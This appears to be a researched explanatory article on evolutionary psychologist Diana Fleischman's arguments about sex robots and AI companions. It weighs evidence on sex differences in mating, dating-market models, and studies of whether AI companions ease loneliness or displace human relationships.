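# Diana Fleischman on AI companions, loneliness and the future of human relationships

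## Who is Diana Fleischman, and what has she said about artificial partners?

Diana Fleischman is an evolutionary psychologist who studies how natural selection may have shaped the way people think, feel and behave, especially when it comes to sex. Since 2018 she has argued that machines able to stand in for a lover will change how men and women deal with one another. Most of her argument concerns sex robots, which are humanlike machines built for sex that can move or converse to some degree. An AI companion, by contrast, is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. It is an AI partner if the user treats it as a boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse. The term "artificial partner" covers both AI partners and sex robots.

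A chatbot becomes a companion when a person uses it as one. Some apps, such as Replika, are built for companionship. But people have also formed companion-like relationships with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), although the companies did not design them for that and call such use rare. A sex robot, by contrast, is hardware that someone has to buy and keep at home. A prediction about one may not hold for the other, so it matters which Fleischman had in mind each time she spoke.

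Fleischman came to evolutionary psychology in spite of her undergraduate teachers. In *Interview with Diana S. Fleischman*, an oral history Sarah Radtke recorded in 2011, Fleischman (2013) recalled a professor who skipped the chapter on the field in a personality course and called the people who worked in it idiots. A course in London won her over. She earned her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in the laboratory of David Buss, a leading researcher on human mating, as the podcaster Razib Khan noted when he interviewed her. She lectured at the University of Portsmouth in England from 2011 to 2020 and later moved to the University of New Mexico. She also writes for the online magazine Aporia and hosts its podcast.

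Much of her research is on disgust, which evolutionary psychologists regard as a defense against infection. With the anthropologist Daniel Fessler, she tested whether women avoid contamination more when their progesterone is high, reasoning that the hormone dampens parts of the immune response and that caution can compensate. In another study, sexual arousal did not change women's disgust or attraction toward men. She told Radtke that she wanted to understand the problems that women in particular had faced over evolutionary time, and called herself a "difference feminist", someone who wants equal opportunities for the sexes and also thinks that their motives differ on average. More recently, she has become interested in how partners train each other. When Prospect profiled her, she was writing a book on the subject, based on the premise that people constantly shape one another's behavior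 with rewards and punishments and might as well do it wisely.

### Her statements on artificial partners

Fleischman's main text on artificial partners is "Uncanny Vulvas", an essay about sex robots that she published in the online magazine Jacobite in 2018. In the same year the philosopher John Danaher, co-editor of a book on the ethics of robot sex, interviewed her for his podcast in *Fleischman on Evolutionary Psychology and Sex Robots*. Danaher's show notes name the essay as the basis for much of the conversation. The recording contains Fleischman's own words, while the notes are Danaher's timestamped outline, so they are good evidence of what the two discussed but much weaker evidence of what she concluded. He numbers three arguments in them: that the rising cost of courtship will drive men to sex robots, that the robots could serve as a treatment for dangerous men, and that women's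 sexual behavior will change too. The notes do not list chatbots as a topic.

Several pieces of coverage followed in November 2020, all about robots or dolls. *The economics of sex robots* (2020), a blog post published on 5 November by an economics teacher, quotes her most fully, with several passages from what he called a post by Fleischman. He placed her passages within his own model, in which men and women bargain over sex as employers and workers bargain over wages. A reader who skims the post could easily attribute that model to her.

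The Hustle's newsletter item *What will sex robots do to society?* paraphrased "a recent article" by Fleischman and quoted one sentence from it. The newsletter's sales forecast and pornography statistics come from elsewhere. Neither the blogger nor The Hustle gave the title of her piece, so it may have been a new text or a reprint of the 2018 essay. The third item is a tabloid story published in the Daily Star on 17 November, *Sex robots 'evolving faster than we can keep up with'* (Rivers, 2020), which reported that she had called AI dolls an "existential risk" in an analysis that also touched on empathy.

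Press coverage in 2020 changed some of Fleischman's wording, and her own sentences are the better guide where the two differ. In the sentence that The Hustle quoted, she described "counterfeit or 'fake' fitness", meaning cues that give a person the feeling of status and sexual popularity, as "evolving much faster than our minds can evolve to contend with them". Rivers applied the same words to sex robots, which narrowed a broad worry about false signals to a single product. The Hustle also reported her as predicting that sex robots would create a surplus of women over men, when she had written that they would "emulate" one.

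Fleischman spoke with the writer Louise Perry on a podcast in March 2023. Prospect's description of an Aporia podcast episode with the two women mentioned surrogacy and choking during sex among the subjects, but no machines. No writing by Fleischman from 2023 to 2026 on AI companions has been found, whether about loneliness, friendship or birth rates.

### Parental investment theory

Fleischman and Danaher talked for more than twenty-five minutes about evolutionary theory and its critics before turning to robots. The theory they discussed was parental investment theory, which the biologist Robert Trivers set out in 1972. Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chances of surviving and reproducing but leaves the parent with less to give to other offspring.

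The reasoning starts from the least that each sex can invest and still have a child. A woman must provide an egg, nine months of pregnancy and, before there was any substitute for breast milk, a long period of nursing, while a man need provide only some sperm and a few minutes. If pregnancy and nursing together take three years, and a woman has about twenty-four fertile years, having a child with a badly chosen father uses up an eighth of them. The same encounter may take the man an afternoon. The possible gains are also unequal, because a woman who sleeps with ten men in a year will have at most one pregnancy, while a man who sleeps with ten women could father ten children.

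On this account, women left more surviving descendants over many generations if they carefully judged a man's health, resources and willingness to stay, and men left more if they took opportunities for sex that required little of them. Selection shaped people's desires, including what they found attractive, how quickly, and what put them off, so nobody had to calculate the advantage. Evolutionary psychologists add that these desires persist even where contraception has removed the original reason for them.

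Trivers' theory is about investment, and sex matters only because one sex usually invests more. Biologists can test this in species such as some pipefish, where the male carries and nourishes the eggs in a pouch. In these species, females compete for mates and males are choosy. The theory explains both these species and the usual pattern, which an appeal to male and female nature could not do.

Humans are a complicated case because fathers often invest heavily in their children. A man who expects to spend twenty years raising children with somebody has good reason to be choosy too. Buss and the psychologist David Schmitt built this into their 1993 sexual strategies theory, which holds that men and women both seek long-term and short-term partners but weigh them differently. The theory predicts that the sexes will be similar when choosing a spouse and differ most when offered sex without commitment.

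### Would people agree to sex with a stranger?

The best-known test of that prediction took place on the campus of Florida State University in 1978, with a repeat in 1982. The psychologists Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield, who published both rounds in 1989, used student helpers of ordinary appearance. Each helper walked up to a stranger of the opposite sex, told the stranger that he or she was very attractive, and then put one of three requests. Each round involved 48 men and 48 women, so sixteen people of each sex heard each request. These were the shares who agreed:

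| Request | Women, 1978 | Men, 1978 | Women, 1982 | Men, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go out tonight | 56% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Come to my apartment | 6% | 69% | 0% | 69% |
| Go to bed with me | 0% | 75% | 0% | 69% |

Women were as willing as men to go on a date, so being approached had not put them off. Men were much more likely to agree to go to the apartment or to bed. The groups were small, and zero acceptances among 32 women is compatible with a true rate of up to about nine percent, but an error of that size could not explain a gap of seventy percentage points.

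Gert Martin Hald and Henrik Høgh-Olesen ran a later version of the experiment in Denmark with almost 400 people and published the results in 2010. Among single people, 59 percent of the men and none of the women agreed to sex. Among people already in a relationship, 18 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women agreed, so having a partner made a very large difference to men's answers. Schmitt discussed experiments of this kind in a popular article, "Which people would agree to have sex with a stranger?", which Danaher linked to in the notes to *Fleischman on Evolutionary Psychology and Sex Robots*.

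Danaher also asked her whether the studies were realistic, which is a fair worry. Saying yes committed the men to nothing, because the helpers ended the encounter once they had an answer. Nobody knows how many of the men would have turned up, and some may have thought it was a joke and played along. Evolutionary psychologists reply that men and women differ in the same direction when the commitment is real, since the people who pay for sex are overwhelmingly men. The way people refused in Florida is also suggestive. Men who declined tended to apologize or explain that they had a girlfriend, whereas women were more likely to ask the man what was wrong with him.

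The objection about safety is harder to answer. A woman who goes home with a strange man runs a risk of violence that a man in her position mostly does not, and she may face more gossip afterward. On this view, her refusal is a sensible response to present risks and only weak evidence about preferences that evolved in the Pleistocene. Clark tried to address this in a follow-up published in 1990, in which a close friend vouched for the stranger as warm and trustworthy. About half of the men and about one in twenty women agreed to sex, which suggests that fear of a stranger was not the whole explanation. However, a friend's assurance is only a limited guarantee of safety, and it doesn't remove the stigma.

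In a 2015 study in Germany, Andreas Baranowski and Heiko Hecht brought volunteers to a laboratory and showed them photographs of strangers who had supposedly agreed to meet them, some for a date and some for sex, in a setting the researchers described as safe. Nearly all the women, like the men, picked at least one person for sex, though the women picked fewer. In studies of imagined offers published in 2011, the psychologist Terri Conley had found that the gap between men's and women's willingness to accept casual sex shrank or vanished when the person asking was a very attractive celebrity. For both sexes, the best predictor of accepting was the belief that the proposer would be good in bed.

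Defenders of the theory can account for much of this. Trivers predicted that women would be choosy, not that they would abstain, and a woman who turns down a stranger on the street but accepts a film star, or one face out of a set of photographs, is being choosy. A theory this flexible risks fitting any result. Even so, the German result rules out one popular reading of the Florida numbers, that women have almost no interest in casual sex. It doesn't change the finding about men. Danger and stigma can explain why women refused, but not why about seven in ten men said yes to a person they had met a minute before. Fleischman's predictions about robots depend mainly on this male appetite for sex without courtship.

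Surveys avoid the problem of the threatening stranger, but they rely on what people say about themselves. Schmitt and many collaborators surveyed about 14,000 people in 48 countries, many of them students, on how many partners they had had and how comfortable they were with sex outside a relationship. Men scored higher than women in every country. The average gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen man would score above a randomly chosen woman about seven times in ten. That difference is substantial, but it leaves a great deal of overlap and is far smaller than the nearly total split on the Florida campus. The responses to the street proposal therefore probably reflect danger and stigma as well as a more modest difference in inclination.

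The gap was also narrower in countries where women had more political and economic power. Psychologists such as Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood, who trace sex differences to social roles, would expect this. Schmitt could answer that the gap didn't disappear in any country. Either way, a claim about what "men" will do when sex with a machine is available is a claim about an average. There is roughly a 30% chance that a given woman is keener on casual sex than a given man. Danaher pressed Fleischman first on the men who do not fit the pattern and then on whether something similar might be true of women.

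## Why does Fleischman expect artificial partners to change dating?

Danaher's outline of the 2018 episode gives one line each to Fleischman's arguments about courtship, dangerous men and women's behavior. It lists his objections as questions, without her answers. No transcript of the episode or of her 2023 podcast with Louise Perry has turned up, and neither has the text of "Uncanny Vulvas". This section therefore presents her conclusions but has to take most of the premises from parental investment theory.

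### The rising cost of courtship

Spelled out, the argument about courtship runs roughly like this:

1. Men, on average, want sex without commitment more than women do.
2. Women can therefore ask for something before they agree to it, such as time, money or signs of devotion.
3. What they ask for is going up.
4. A sex robot asks for nothing beyond its purchase price, and robots will get better and cheaper.
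5. So some men who would have courted women will turn to robots.

The campus experiments and the survey of 48 countries support the starting point, at least as a claim about averages. The claim that courtship is getting more demanding is shakier. Danaher's outline gives no reason for it. A common explanation is that women prefer men who earn more than they do (hypergamy) and that fewer men now qualify. Quillette's *Debra Soh on Sextinction and the Sex Recession* (2026) applies this to Toronto, where Soh, a writer on sex research, sees many women with good jobs and few men to match them. The few men with both a steady job and sex appeal have what Quillette calls a "seller's market".

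If that is right, courtship has become harder for men who earn less and easier for some others. A man with several women interested in him has little reason to want a robot, while the men who find courtship harder are also the least able to spend thousands of dollars on one.

The machines were mostly a forecast when Fleischman wrote her essay. A few months earlier, Kate Devlin, a computing lecturer researching a book on the subject, told Wilton in *Beyond sex robots* that sex robots did not really exist. There was little more than mechanized dolls with some chatbot software.

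Danaher spent about nine minutes of the episode on women. He asked whether something similar might be true of them, and then whether courtship isn't a much greater burden for women than for men. Both questions are difficult for the argument, because the theory behind it holds that a bad sexual choice has always had worse consequences for women. Women may also face violence from a date. If people turn to machines to avoid such burdens, women should be the most likely to do so. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a similar suggestion that January in a Bloomberg column whose title proposed that sex robots might make men, not women, obsolete. She announced the column on her blog, mathbabe, in *Bring on the Sex Robots!* (2018).

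A defender of Fleischman could answer that a robot replaces less of what women want. The history of vibrators supports this answer. About half of American women had used one by 2009, many of them with a partner, according to a national survey by the sex researcher Debra Herbenick, and women did not leave dating in large numbers. A commenter on mathbabe thought that robots would be better than vibrators but would also not replace being close to another person.

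But women buy fantasies too, including romance novels from Mills & Boon, the British publisher mentioned in Danaher's description of the episode. In a well-known reading from evolutionary psychology, Catherine Salmon and Donald Symons's *Warrior Lovers* (2001) treats the romance novel as the female counterpart of pornography. Pornography gives men sex without courtship, while romance novels give women a long courtship by a desirable man who ends up devoted to one woman. On that view, a machine that replaced men for women would have to be good at courting them, which no doll could do in 2018.

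### Robots as a treatment for dangerous men

Fleischman's argument about dangerous men depends on why they are dangerous. Giving a man a robot protects other people if he is a threat because of a sexual urge that the robot satisfies. Danaher does not specify in his outline which men he and Fleischman had in mind. "Dangerous" could describe someone with a compulsion to hurt women, or a much larger group of young men with no partner and few prospects.

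The evolutionary psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly argued in 1985 that young, single, jobless men commit so much violence because taking risks used to be worthwhile for men with little chance of finding a mate. In 2023, William Costello and David Buss suggested that pornography and video games may be sedating the many young men who now go without sex, which could explain why there has not been more violence. A sex robot would presumably sedate them more strongly.

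Danaher asked whether robots might embolden such men instead of satisfying them. In her legal essay *Sex Lex Machina* (2019), Suk Gersen set out both possibilities. Robots might be a safe outlet for people who would otherwise harm others, and might even train them to be more respectful. But a relationship in which one side only serves might also lead to the abuse of human partners. She concluded that nobody knew. Reason reported that two doctors, Chantal Cox-George and Susan Bewley, searched the medical literature and found no primary data on the health aspects of using sex robots.

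The closest evidence comes from other outlets, and it is mixed. Indoor prostitution was legal in Rhode Island for several years until 2009. The economists Scott Cunningham and Manisha Shah found that reported rapes fell by about 30 percent in that period, which suggests that some men substitute one outlet for another. However, this evidence comes from a single state, and a person selling sex can refuse a client or call the police. In Brad Bushman's 2002 experiment on anger, by contrast, students who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who sat quietly.

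Behaviorism, which interests Fleischman, gives some support to Danaher's worry. Behaviorists expect people to repeat what brings them a reward, and a man who acts out violence on a robot and enjoys it has been rewarded for violence. People can learn that an act is rewarded in one setting and not in another. Most boxers, for example, don't hit strangers. But that learning depends on telling the settings apart, and manufacturers are trying to make robots as much like women as they can. The risk that habits learned on a robot will carry over to women grows as robots become better substitutes for them.

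He also asked whether the proposal would stigmatize everyone else who owns a robot. If doctors prescribe robots to sex offenders, a neighbor who learns that a widower has one may assume he is an offender. The stigma might also deter dangerous men from getting a robot, since owning one would identify them as dangerous.

He also asked about a 2001 episode of the cartoon *Futurama*, in which a mock educational film shows a boy who gives up his paper route once he has a robot girlfriend, because he had only been earning money to take out the girl next door. Artificial partners might dull useful ambition as well as violence, and a policy that calmed a few dangerous men could make many harmless ones idle. Finally, Danaher asked whether the whole idea was ethically second-best. He doesn't favor banning the machines, however, and his *Building better sex robots* takes feminist pornography as a model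 for responding to objectionable ones.

### What would women do?

Danaher's outline lists about six minutes on the effect on women's sexual behavior, but not the direction of that effect. The best clue is Fleischman's statement, quoted in 2020, that robots would "emulate" a surplus of women. In *Too Many Women?* (1983), a study of real surpluses, Marcia Guttentag and Paul Secord argued that the scarcer sex sets the terms of relationships, so when women outnumber men, men commit less and casual sex becomes more common. Jeremy Uecker and Mark Regnerus reported a similar pattern at American colleges in 2010. Where women made up more of the student body, they went on fewer traditional dates and had a lower opinion of the men on campus, but were more likely to be sexually active.

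A robot would imitate only part of a surplus, though, because it can't have children with a man or share the rent. If the men who mainly want sex stay home with robots, a larger share of the men who still ask women out will want a relationship, and women could then ask for more commitment. The opposite prediction has had more publicity. Reason's *Sex, Love, and Robots* described men on blogs and Reddit who looked forward to women lowering their expectations and working harder on their looks. Nothing in Danaher's outline shows that Fleischman shared those hopes.

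### An illustration with 100 men and 100 women

Much depends on who leaves the mating market for artificial partners, as a small example (not Fleischman's) shows. Suppose a market has 100 men and 100 women, and each sex is ranked from 1 to 100 by mate value, meaning how desirable a person is to others looking for a partner. Everyone agrees on the ranking. If they all pair up with the best person who will have them, the top man ends up with the top woman, and so on down to the last couple. Now suppose some people leave for artificial partners.

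| Who leaves | Couples | Women still looking | Partner of the 50th woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 50th man |
| 20 men from all ranks | 80 | 20 | about the 62nd man |
| The 20 highest-ranked men | 80 | 20 | 70th man |
| The 20 lowest-ranked men | 80 | 20 | 50th man |
| 20 of each sex from all ranks | 80 | 0 | about the 50th man |
| The 20 lowest-ranked men and 20 highest-ranked women | 80 | 0 | 30th man |

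When 20 men of all ranks leave, nearly every woman must settle for a lower-ranked man, and 20 women find no partner. If 20 women leave as well, the people who remain get about the same partners they would have had anyway. There are fewer couples, but neither sex gains an advantage.

Fleischman's argument about courtship implies that the men who leave dating would mostly be the lowest-ranked, since they put the most into courtship and get the least from it. The 50th woman would then notice no change. The lowest-ranked women would lose a possible partner, though some of them might have preferred to stay single anyway. Women in general would be greatly affected only if desirable men left, and these are the men in Soh's seller's market.

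However, robots could change the terms of dating, and put pressure on women, even if no man gave it up. A man with a robot at home can turn down a date that demands too much of him, just as a worker with savings can turn down a bad job. This holds only to the extent that men regard a robot as a real alternative to a woman, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

In the last row, which is the least intuitive, high-earning women give up on men and low-earning men give up on women, so every woman who remains moves up 20 places.

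### Is dating a market at all?

Paul Eastwick, a psychologist who studies attraction, would object to the ranking. In a podcast interview summarized in PsyPost's *Psychology professor challenges the idea that dating is a marketplace* (2026), he denied that people have an objective mate value. He argued that because human infants need so much care, our ancestors did better with a compatible and cooperative partner than with the highest-status one available.

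Eastwick's best-known evidence comes from speed dating. In 2008 he and Eli Finkel asked 163 students what they wanted in a partner and then had them meet a series of candidates. Men said they cared more about looks and women said they cared more about earning prospects, but when they met the candidates, each trait predicted men's and women's interest about equally well. Eastwick and his colleagues found the same in a 2014 review of many studies, in which looks mattered a good deal to both sexes and earning prospects only a little. He also found that couples who had known each other for a long time before dating were less closely matched in looks than couples who got together soon after meeting. Agreement about who is desirable seems to fade as people get to know each other.

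In reply, the evolutionary psychologist Norman Li and his colleagues argued in 2013 that students at a speed-dating event are all fairly presentable and headed for decent careers, so nobody has to reject a person for falling below a minimum standard of looks or status. When Li's team added people with low status or plain looks to the pool, the sex difference reappeared. Men screened more on looks and women more on status, at least when considering a long-term partner.

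Both findings can be true, because women may want a partner with a minimum level of status but care little about status above it. That would still make courtship very hard for some men, but it would undermine the idea that women keep raising their standards as they earn more. Eastwick adds that couples in which the woman is better educated are not at higher risk of divorce. He partly blames dating apps, which invite people to filter by height or education before they meet. If so, men who feel they can't meet women's standards might do better to meet women in person than to buy a robot.

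Eastwick's speed-dating evidence weakens the hypergamy explanation for rising costs and any prediction that relies on a single ranking of mate value, including the ones in the table. It doesn't affect Fleischman's starting premise, because speed dating doesn't measure the desire for sex without commitment.

### From robots to chatbots

The closest Fleischman is known to have come to discussing AI partners is a podcast she hosted with the psychologist Paul Bloom in June 2025. The description in Aporia's *Paul Bloom* (2025) lists artificial intelligence and human dating among the topics but doesn't make clear whether they discussed the two together. Meanwhile, the robot business has moved toward conversation. In *Rebranding Sex Robots*, Masterson and Robert examined 86 interviews and press releases from the manufacturer Realbotix and found that the company now emphasizes its robots' social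 intelligence.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. PsyPost's *Study explores how virtual girlfriend experiences tap evolved relationship motivations* describes an evolutionary account of the "girlfriend experience", a paid encounter that imitates a relationship. In person, this takes money, effort and physical presence. An AI companion is available at any hour and adapts to the user, who avoids rejection, conflict and the need to compromise. Marisa Cohen, a family therapist, similarly told WBUR (2025) that people find these partners easier than human beings, who have motives of their own. A chatbot subscription also costs far less than a robot, so the men with the strongest reason to leave dating could afford to do so.

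The reasoning about sex applies less well to chatbots. A chatbot can write erotica, but it has no body, which was the point of the robot. A dangerous man could describe his fantasies to it, but on the evidence so far it's hard to see that as a treatment. The missing body matters in romance too. Windsor Johnston (2025), an NPR reporter, took an AI man called Javier to dinner and found him attentive when she talked about missing her husband. But she wrote that he couldn't reach across the table, and she decided against more dates of this kind.

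Chatbots are good at listening to people and courting them. The Free Press interviewed women with AI boyfriends. Karolina Pomian, a 28-year-old in Poland, had sworn off men after a date that left her afraid for her safety. She became attached to a character on the chatbot service Character.AI and compared the experience to reading romance books, which people enjoy although they know the story isn't true. Anna, a woman in her late forties, downloaded a companion app after several failed relationships, the last of them abusive. She thought that women had more to gain from AI partners than men because women want someone who will listen to them, and that men with AI girlfriends care more about generating sexy pictures.

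Anna's account agrees with Fleischman's theory about how the sexes differ but contradicts the forecast about who will turn to machines. Both women's reasons also fit Danaher's question about drawbacks, since fear and abuse had made relationships with men difficult for them. Two interviews show that women as well as men can turn to machines, but not how common this is or whether more women than men do it. Public weddings have also involved both sexes. UnHerd's *Do androids dream of electric sheets* (2019) described two men, one of whom had married a robot he designed and the other a hologram. Psychiatric Times (2026) described a much-discussed Japanese ceremony in which a woman, Noguchi, married Klaus, who appeared on her phone.

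These women have not necessarily left the dating market. Anna had lost interest in dating before she found an app she liked, so the chatbot may have filled an existing gap. Pomian later met a human boyfriend on Reddit. She still talks to chatbots when she is lonely, and he doesn't mind. Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy's *Romantic AI Is Surprisingly Common* describes a survey by Brian Willoughby and colleagues that suggests her case is not so unusual. In it, people in committed relationships were more likely than singles to use romantic AI. A therapist's blog is a weak source for a survey, but if the finding holds, counting users will greatly overstate how many people have stopped looking for a human partner.

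The prediction about women's behavior depends more on the difference between men's and women's use of AI partners than on total use. Robots could mimic a surplus of women only if men used them much more than women did. If women take up AI partners at a similar rate, and from similar ranks in the dating market, the women who keep dating face no extra competition and have no reason to change their terms.

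## Do AI companions relieve loneliness or replace human bonds?

Fleischman came closest to this question in her 2020 warning about sex robots. According to a University of Portsmouth record of the story by Rivers, her analysis concerned the potentially dangerous role of sex dolls in people's "evolving understanding of empathy". The article behind the story has not been found, so it is unclear why she called the dolls an "existential risk", a phrase that normally means a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.

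Fleischman's sentence about fake fitness is very similar to an argument that the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, whom she later married, made in 2006. Miller suggested that humans have not heard from aliens because the aliens are too absorbed in their own entertainment to explore space. He argued that technology gets better at supplying "fake fitness", the feeling of surviving and reproducing successfully, faster than minds develop resistance to it. If Fleischman had this argument in mind, her alarming phrase makes more sense, but the surviving quotations don't show that she accepted Miller's conclusion.

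### Evolutionary mismatch

Both arguments rely on evolutionary mismatch, a poor fit between a trait shaped by past conditions and a new environment. Animals cannot directly perceive what will help them leave descendants, so they respond to cues that accompanied it in the past. An imitation can sometimes trigger a stronger response than the real thing. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. This tendency does wild chicks no harm because they don't encounter such rods.

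In Built In's *Love in the Age of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks applies similar reasoning to chatbots. Primates build alliances by grooming each other, and humans do much of this by talking. Our ancestors heard language only from other people, so they had no reason to evolve doubts about whether a speaker was human.

Bo Winegard, an editor at Aporia, offers a gloomier version in *Counterfeit people are here to replace you*. He compares chatbots to fast food, which satisfies cravings for fat and sugar that were useful when both were scarce. He also expects people to become less valuable to one another. A man who can discuss baseball or relativity with a tireless machine has less reason to court a woman who knows a bit about both, and a couple with easy alternatives may not bother to make up after a fight. Winegard's evidence about chatbots is a few press stories, including one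 about a young man who withdrew from his friends and family while talking to a chatbot and later killed himself.

In 2018 Fleischman considered whether sex robots might calm dangerous men. Danaher's outline of their conversation ends with the question of whether people who object to the robots on ethical grounds underestimate the constraints of evolved psychology. The slowness of evolution can support arguments for or against the robots. If men's desires won't change, giving them a harmless outlet may work better than disapproval. But if minds can't adapt quickly, people will have little defense against imitations that improve every year. Which concern matters more depends on what people give up for the machine. Evolutionary theory can't settle that, because things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as novels and reading glasses, aren't necessarily harmful.

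The comparison with fast food does lead to predictions, though. Talking to an AI companion should make a lonely person feel better at once, but the benefit should not build up over time if the chatbot lacks something that human company provides. If the chatbot also dulls the person's appetite for company, they should spend less time with other people, which would be displacement.

### Does a conversation help?

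There is fairly good evidence that AI companions provide immediate relief from loneliness. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues randomly assigned people to different activities and asked how lonely they felt before and after. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help them.

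In a further week-long study, the companion kept reducing loneliness each day. The researchers then varied the chatbot's behavior to find out why it worked. Its general competence made some difference, but feeling heard mattered most, meaning that the chatbot seemed to pay attention and respond with understanding.

These experiments have two main limits. Talking to a stranger through a screen is a low standard of human company, so the results don't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. And after an activity obviously meant to cheer them up, people may report feeling better partly because they think they should.

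### Does regular use help?

No large randomized trial has followed users of AI companions for many months. The best-known long trial, reported in 2025 by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, lasted four weeks. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups. The groups differed in whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how expressive its voice was, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

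On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study and also socialized slightly less. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it and a group without a chatbot might have changed in the same way.

The researchers assigned conversation topics at random, so the trial does provide good evidence about their effects. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they also tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, which *When the market asks no price*, an article on chatbots and mental health, cites as a sign that people's ways of coping are deteriorating. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this result is no better evidence of cause than a survey would be. *Human-like conversational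 agents as social partners*, a review of the field, is more cautious about the evidence from such longer trials, concluding that the outcome depends on whether people have access to a chatbot, how they use it and how vulnerable they are.

Another set of month-long trials, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, comes closer to testing the comparison with junk food. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user and assigned 3,532 people to different versions and amounts of exposure. The more relationship-seeking chatbots appealed to people at first, but over the weeks people enjoyed them less, even as they became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. *When the market asks no price* reports that 23.4 percent of participants fitted this pattern of wanting more while liking less. A month of heavy use brought no detectable benefit to psychological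 or social health.

That is roughly what we would expect if the mismatch argument were right, but also if most participants were already fine and had little to gain. People who look for an AI companion because they are lonely may respond differently from people whom researchers recruit and assign to one.

### Why are heavy users less happy?

Yutong Zhang of Stanford led a study of people who had made that choice themselves. An early version, released in 2025, drew on a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated more than 4,000 chat sessions. People who used the chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively, confided in them a lot and had little support from other people.

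The study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour on 4 August 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog post on the paper, Zhang called AI companionship a "social snack" that lacks what people need for long-term emotional health. The post contrasts the finding with human friendship, in which one person's confession invites another and the two grow closer, whereas a chatbot has nothing of its own to confide.

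This explanation is plausible, but a survey can't establish the claim in the post's subtitle that AI companions deepen loneliness. People going through a divorce or depression have more to confide than people whose lives are going well, and they would have lower well-being whether or not they used a chatbot. Zhang and her colleagues also found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. The trial at MIT and OpenAI gives their interpretation some independent support, since people assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier.

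Comparing the loneliness of companion app users with everyone else's can be misleading. Suppose people who download an app start with an average loneliness of 60 out of 100, while everyone else averages 40, and the app then lowers its users' loneliness by five points. A survey taken afterward would find the users 15 points lonelier than everyone else, even though the app had helped all of them. If the loneliest users also talk to the app the longest, heavy users will look worse off than light users.

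In interviews for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, people who used chatbots for companionship or support usually said they turned to them "When I'm alone". They mentioned bouts of insomnia and the time before a date. In these accounts, people were alone before they turned to the chatbot, at least on a given evening. But chatbot use could also make people lonelier. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues, which found that loneliness and chatbot use were positively linked in both directions. For example, a lonely person may start talking to a chatbot, put off calling a friend and be lonelier a month later.

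### Do people spend less time with each other?

*When the market asks no price* also says that researchers have documented Character.AI users forming bonds that progressively displace their social lives. If this refers to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it is a misreading, because a single survey cannot show a progressive change. To detect displacement, researchers need to track how much companion users and similar non-users see their friends over time.

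Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their dealings with family and friends more. But this was their own impression, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so seeing it that way may not have caused the difference.

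The result is evidence against light use causing a large, rapid displacement of human contact, but it can't exclude a small effect. It is also weak evidence about people who spend hours a day with an AI partner, because ten minutes of use can't displace much. Even heavy users might be giving up television rather than time with friends.

Existing users give a more favorable account. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 23 percent said it had stimulated their relationships with other people and 8 percent said it had displaced them. Dolan (2026) notes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that 90 percent of the students surveyed were lonely and 90 percent felt at least moderately supported by the app. But students who had tried Replika and disliked it would have stopped using it before the survey, and people aren't always good judges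 of why they see less of their friends.

National trends can't settle the question either. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* cites research showing that the average American's time with friends fell from an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. The pandemic accounts for part of the drop, but the decline began well before it, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. Something else had already reduced the time people spent with friends when AI companions arrived.

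### Attachment and addiction

Counting hours can miss emotional displacement. Winegard cites a woman who worried that she was investing her emotional resources in ChatGPT instead of her husband. She could spend as many evenings with him as before and still take her troubles to the chatbot first.

Psychologists would ask whether the chatbot had become an attachment figure, which requires more than affection. A person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, feels secure enough because of it to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. A 2026 review in Addictive Behaviors Reports, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, applied these criteria to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan reports that people clearly formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies didn't show that these bonds met all the criteria for attachment.

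They didn't show a distinct behavioral addiction either. Addiction would require a person to lose control over the habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or continue despite real harm. Using a chatbot for reassurance every night isn't enough by itself. The review also has weaknesses. The original records of its database search were lost, so the selection had to be reconstructed, and the 12 studies are not presented as exhaustive. The review shows that researchers have often used the words "attachment" and "addiction" too loosely, but not that nobody is attached or addicted.

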